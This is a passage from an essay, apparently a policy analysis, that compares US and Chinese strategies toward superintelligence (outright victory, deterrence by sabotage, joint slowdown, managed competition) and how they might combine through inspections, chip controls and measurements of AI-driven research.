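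| Winning outright | Which country and political system shapes the world | Almost none | Low, apart from good intelligence | Washington expects it and relies on its own strength |
| Deterrence by sabotage | A rival's superintelligence, whether controlled or not | Low, but each must believe the other will leave harmless projects alone | High, because a mistake could start a war | The other side sabotages the project, if it finds out in time |
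| Joint slowdown | Loss of control, which would harm both | Some, especially before inspections begin | Very high | The honest side may fall behind before it notices |

Winning outright and deterrence need the least trust but carry the largest risk of conflict, because each side protects itself by threatening or weakening the other. A joint slowdown threatens neither country, but it needs more trust because a country that cheats successfully could gain more from it than from either of the other strategies.

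### Which strategies fit together

Winning in Pottinger and Gallagher's sense is the hardest strategy to combine with the others. Chinese leaders will not help inspect laboratories or answer a warning line to support a policy meant to end their system of government. The military part is easier to combine with Rudd's approach. He also wants strong American forces, and stronger defences for Taiwan would make his red lines more believable.

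Aschenbrenner's plan conflicts with deterrence. He wants the United States to build a long lead, but *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival would sabotage that kind of bid for dominance. The United States could safely build such a lead only if the threat of sabotage failed to deter it.

However, deterrence could support a slowdown. No higher authority can enforce a treaty between two great powers, so the possibility of sabotage would give each side a reason not to cheat. Verification would in turn make sabotage less likely, because a government that can check a suspicious data centre doesn't have to attack it. But inspections would also make sabotage easier, because inspectors would learn where a country's most important AI projects are and how it protects them. Beijing or Washington might refuse inspections for that reason alone.

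Amodei's position combines a slowdown with much of the case for winning. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. The Cold War offers some precedent for restricting a rival's technology while negotiating with it, since Western governments kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union throughout the arms talks of the 1970s. But those restrictions did not put Moscow behind in the missiles under negotiation. Chip controls restrict the same technology that a slowdown would regulate, so Washington would probably have to say which controls it would relax if China agreed to slow down and let others verify it.

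The request in *Pacing the Frontier* fits most easily with managed competition. Bessent and He could add the tools for pacing to their dialogue without either country promising to use them. American and Chinese engineers could test ways to measure how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI, starting on an ordinary computing cluster with no secret models. Both governments would need that measurement for a speed limit and also for deterrence, since neither can draw a red line around self-improving AI until it can tell when a laboratory has crossed it.
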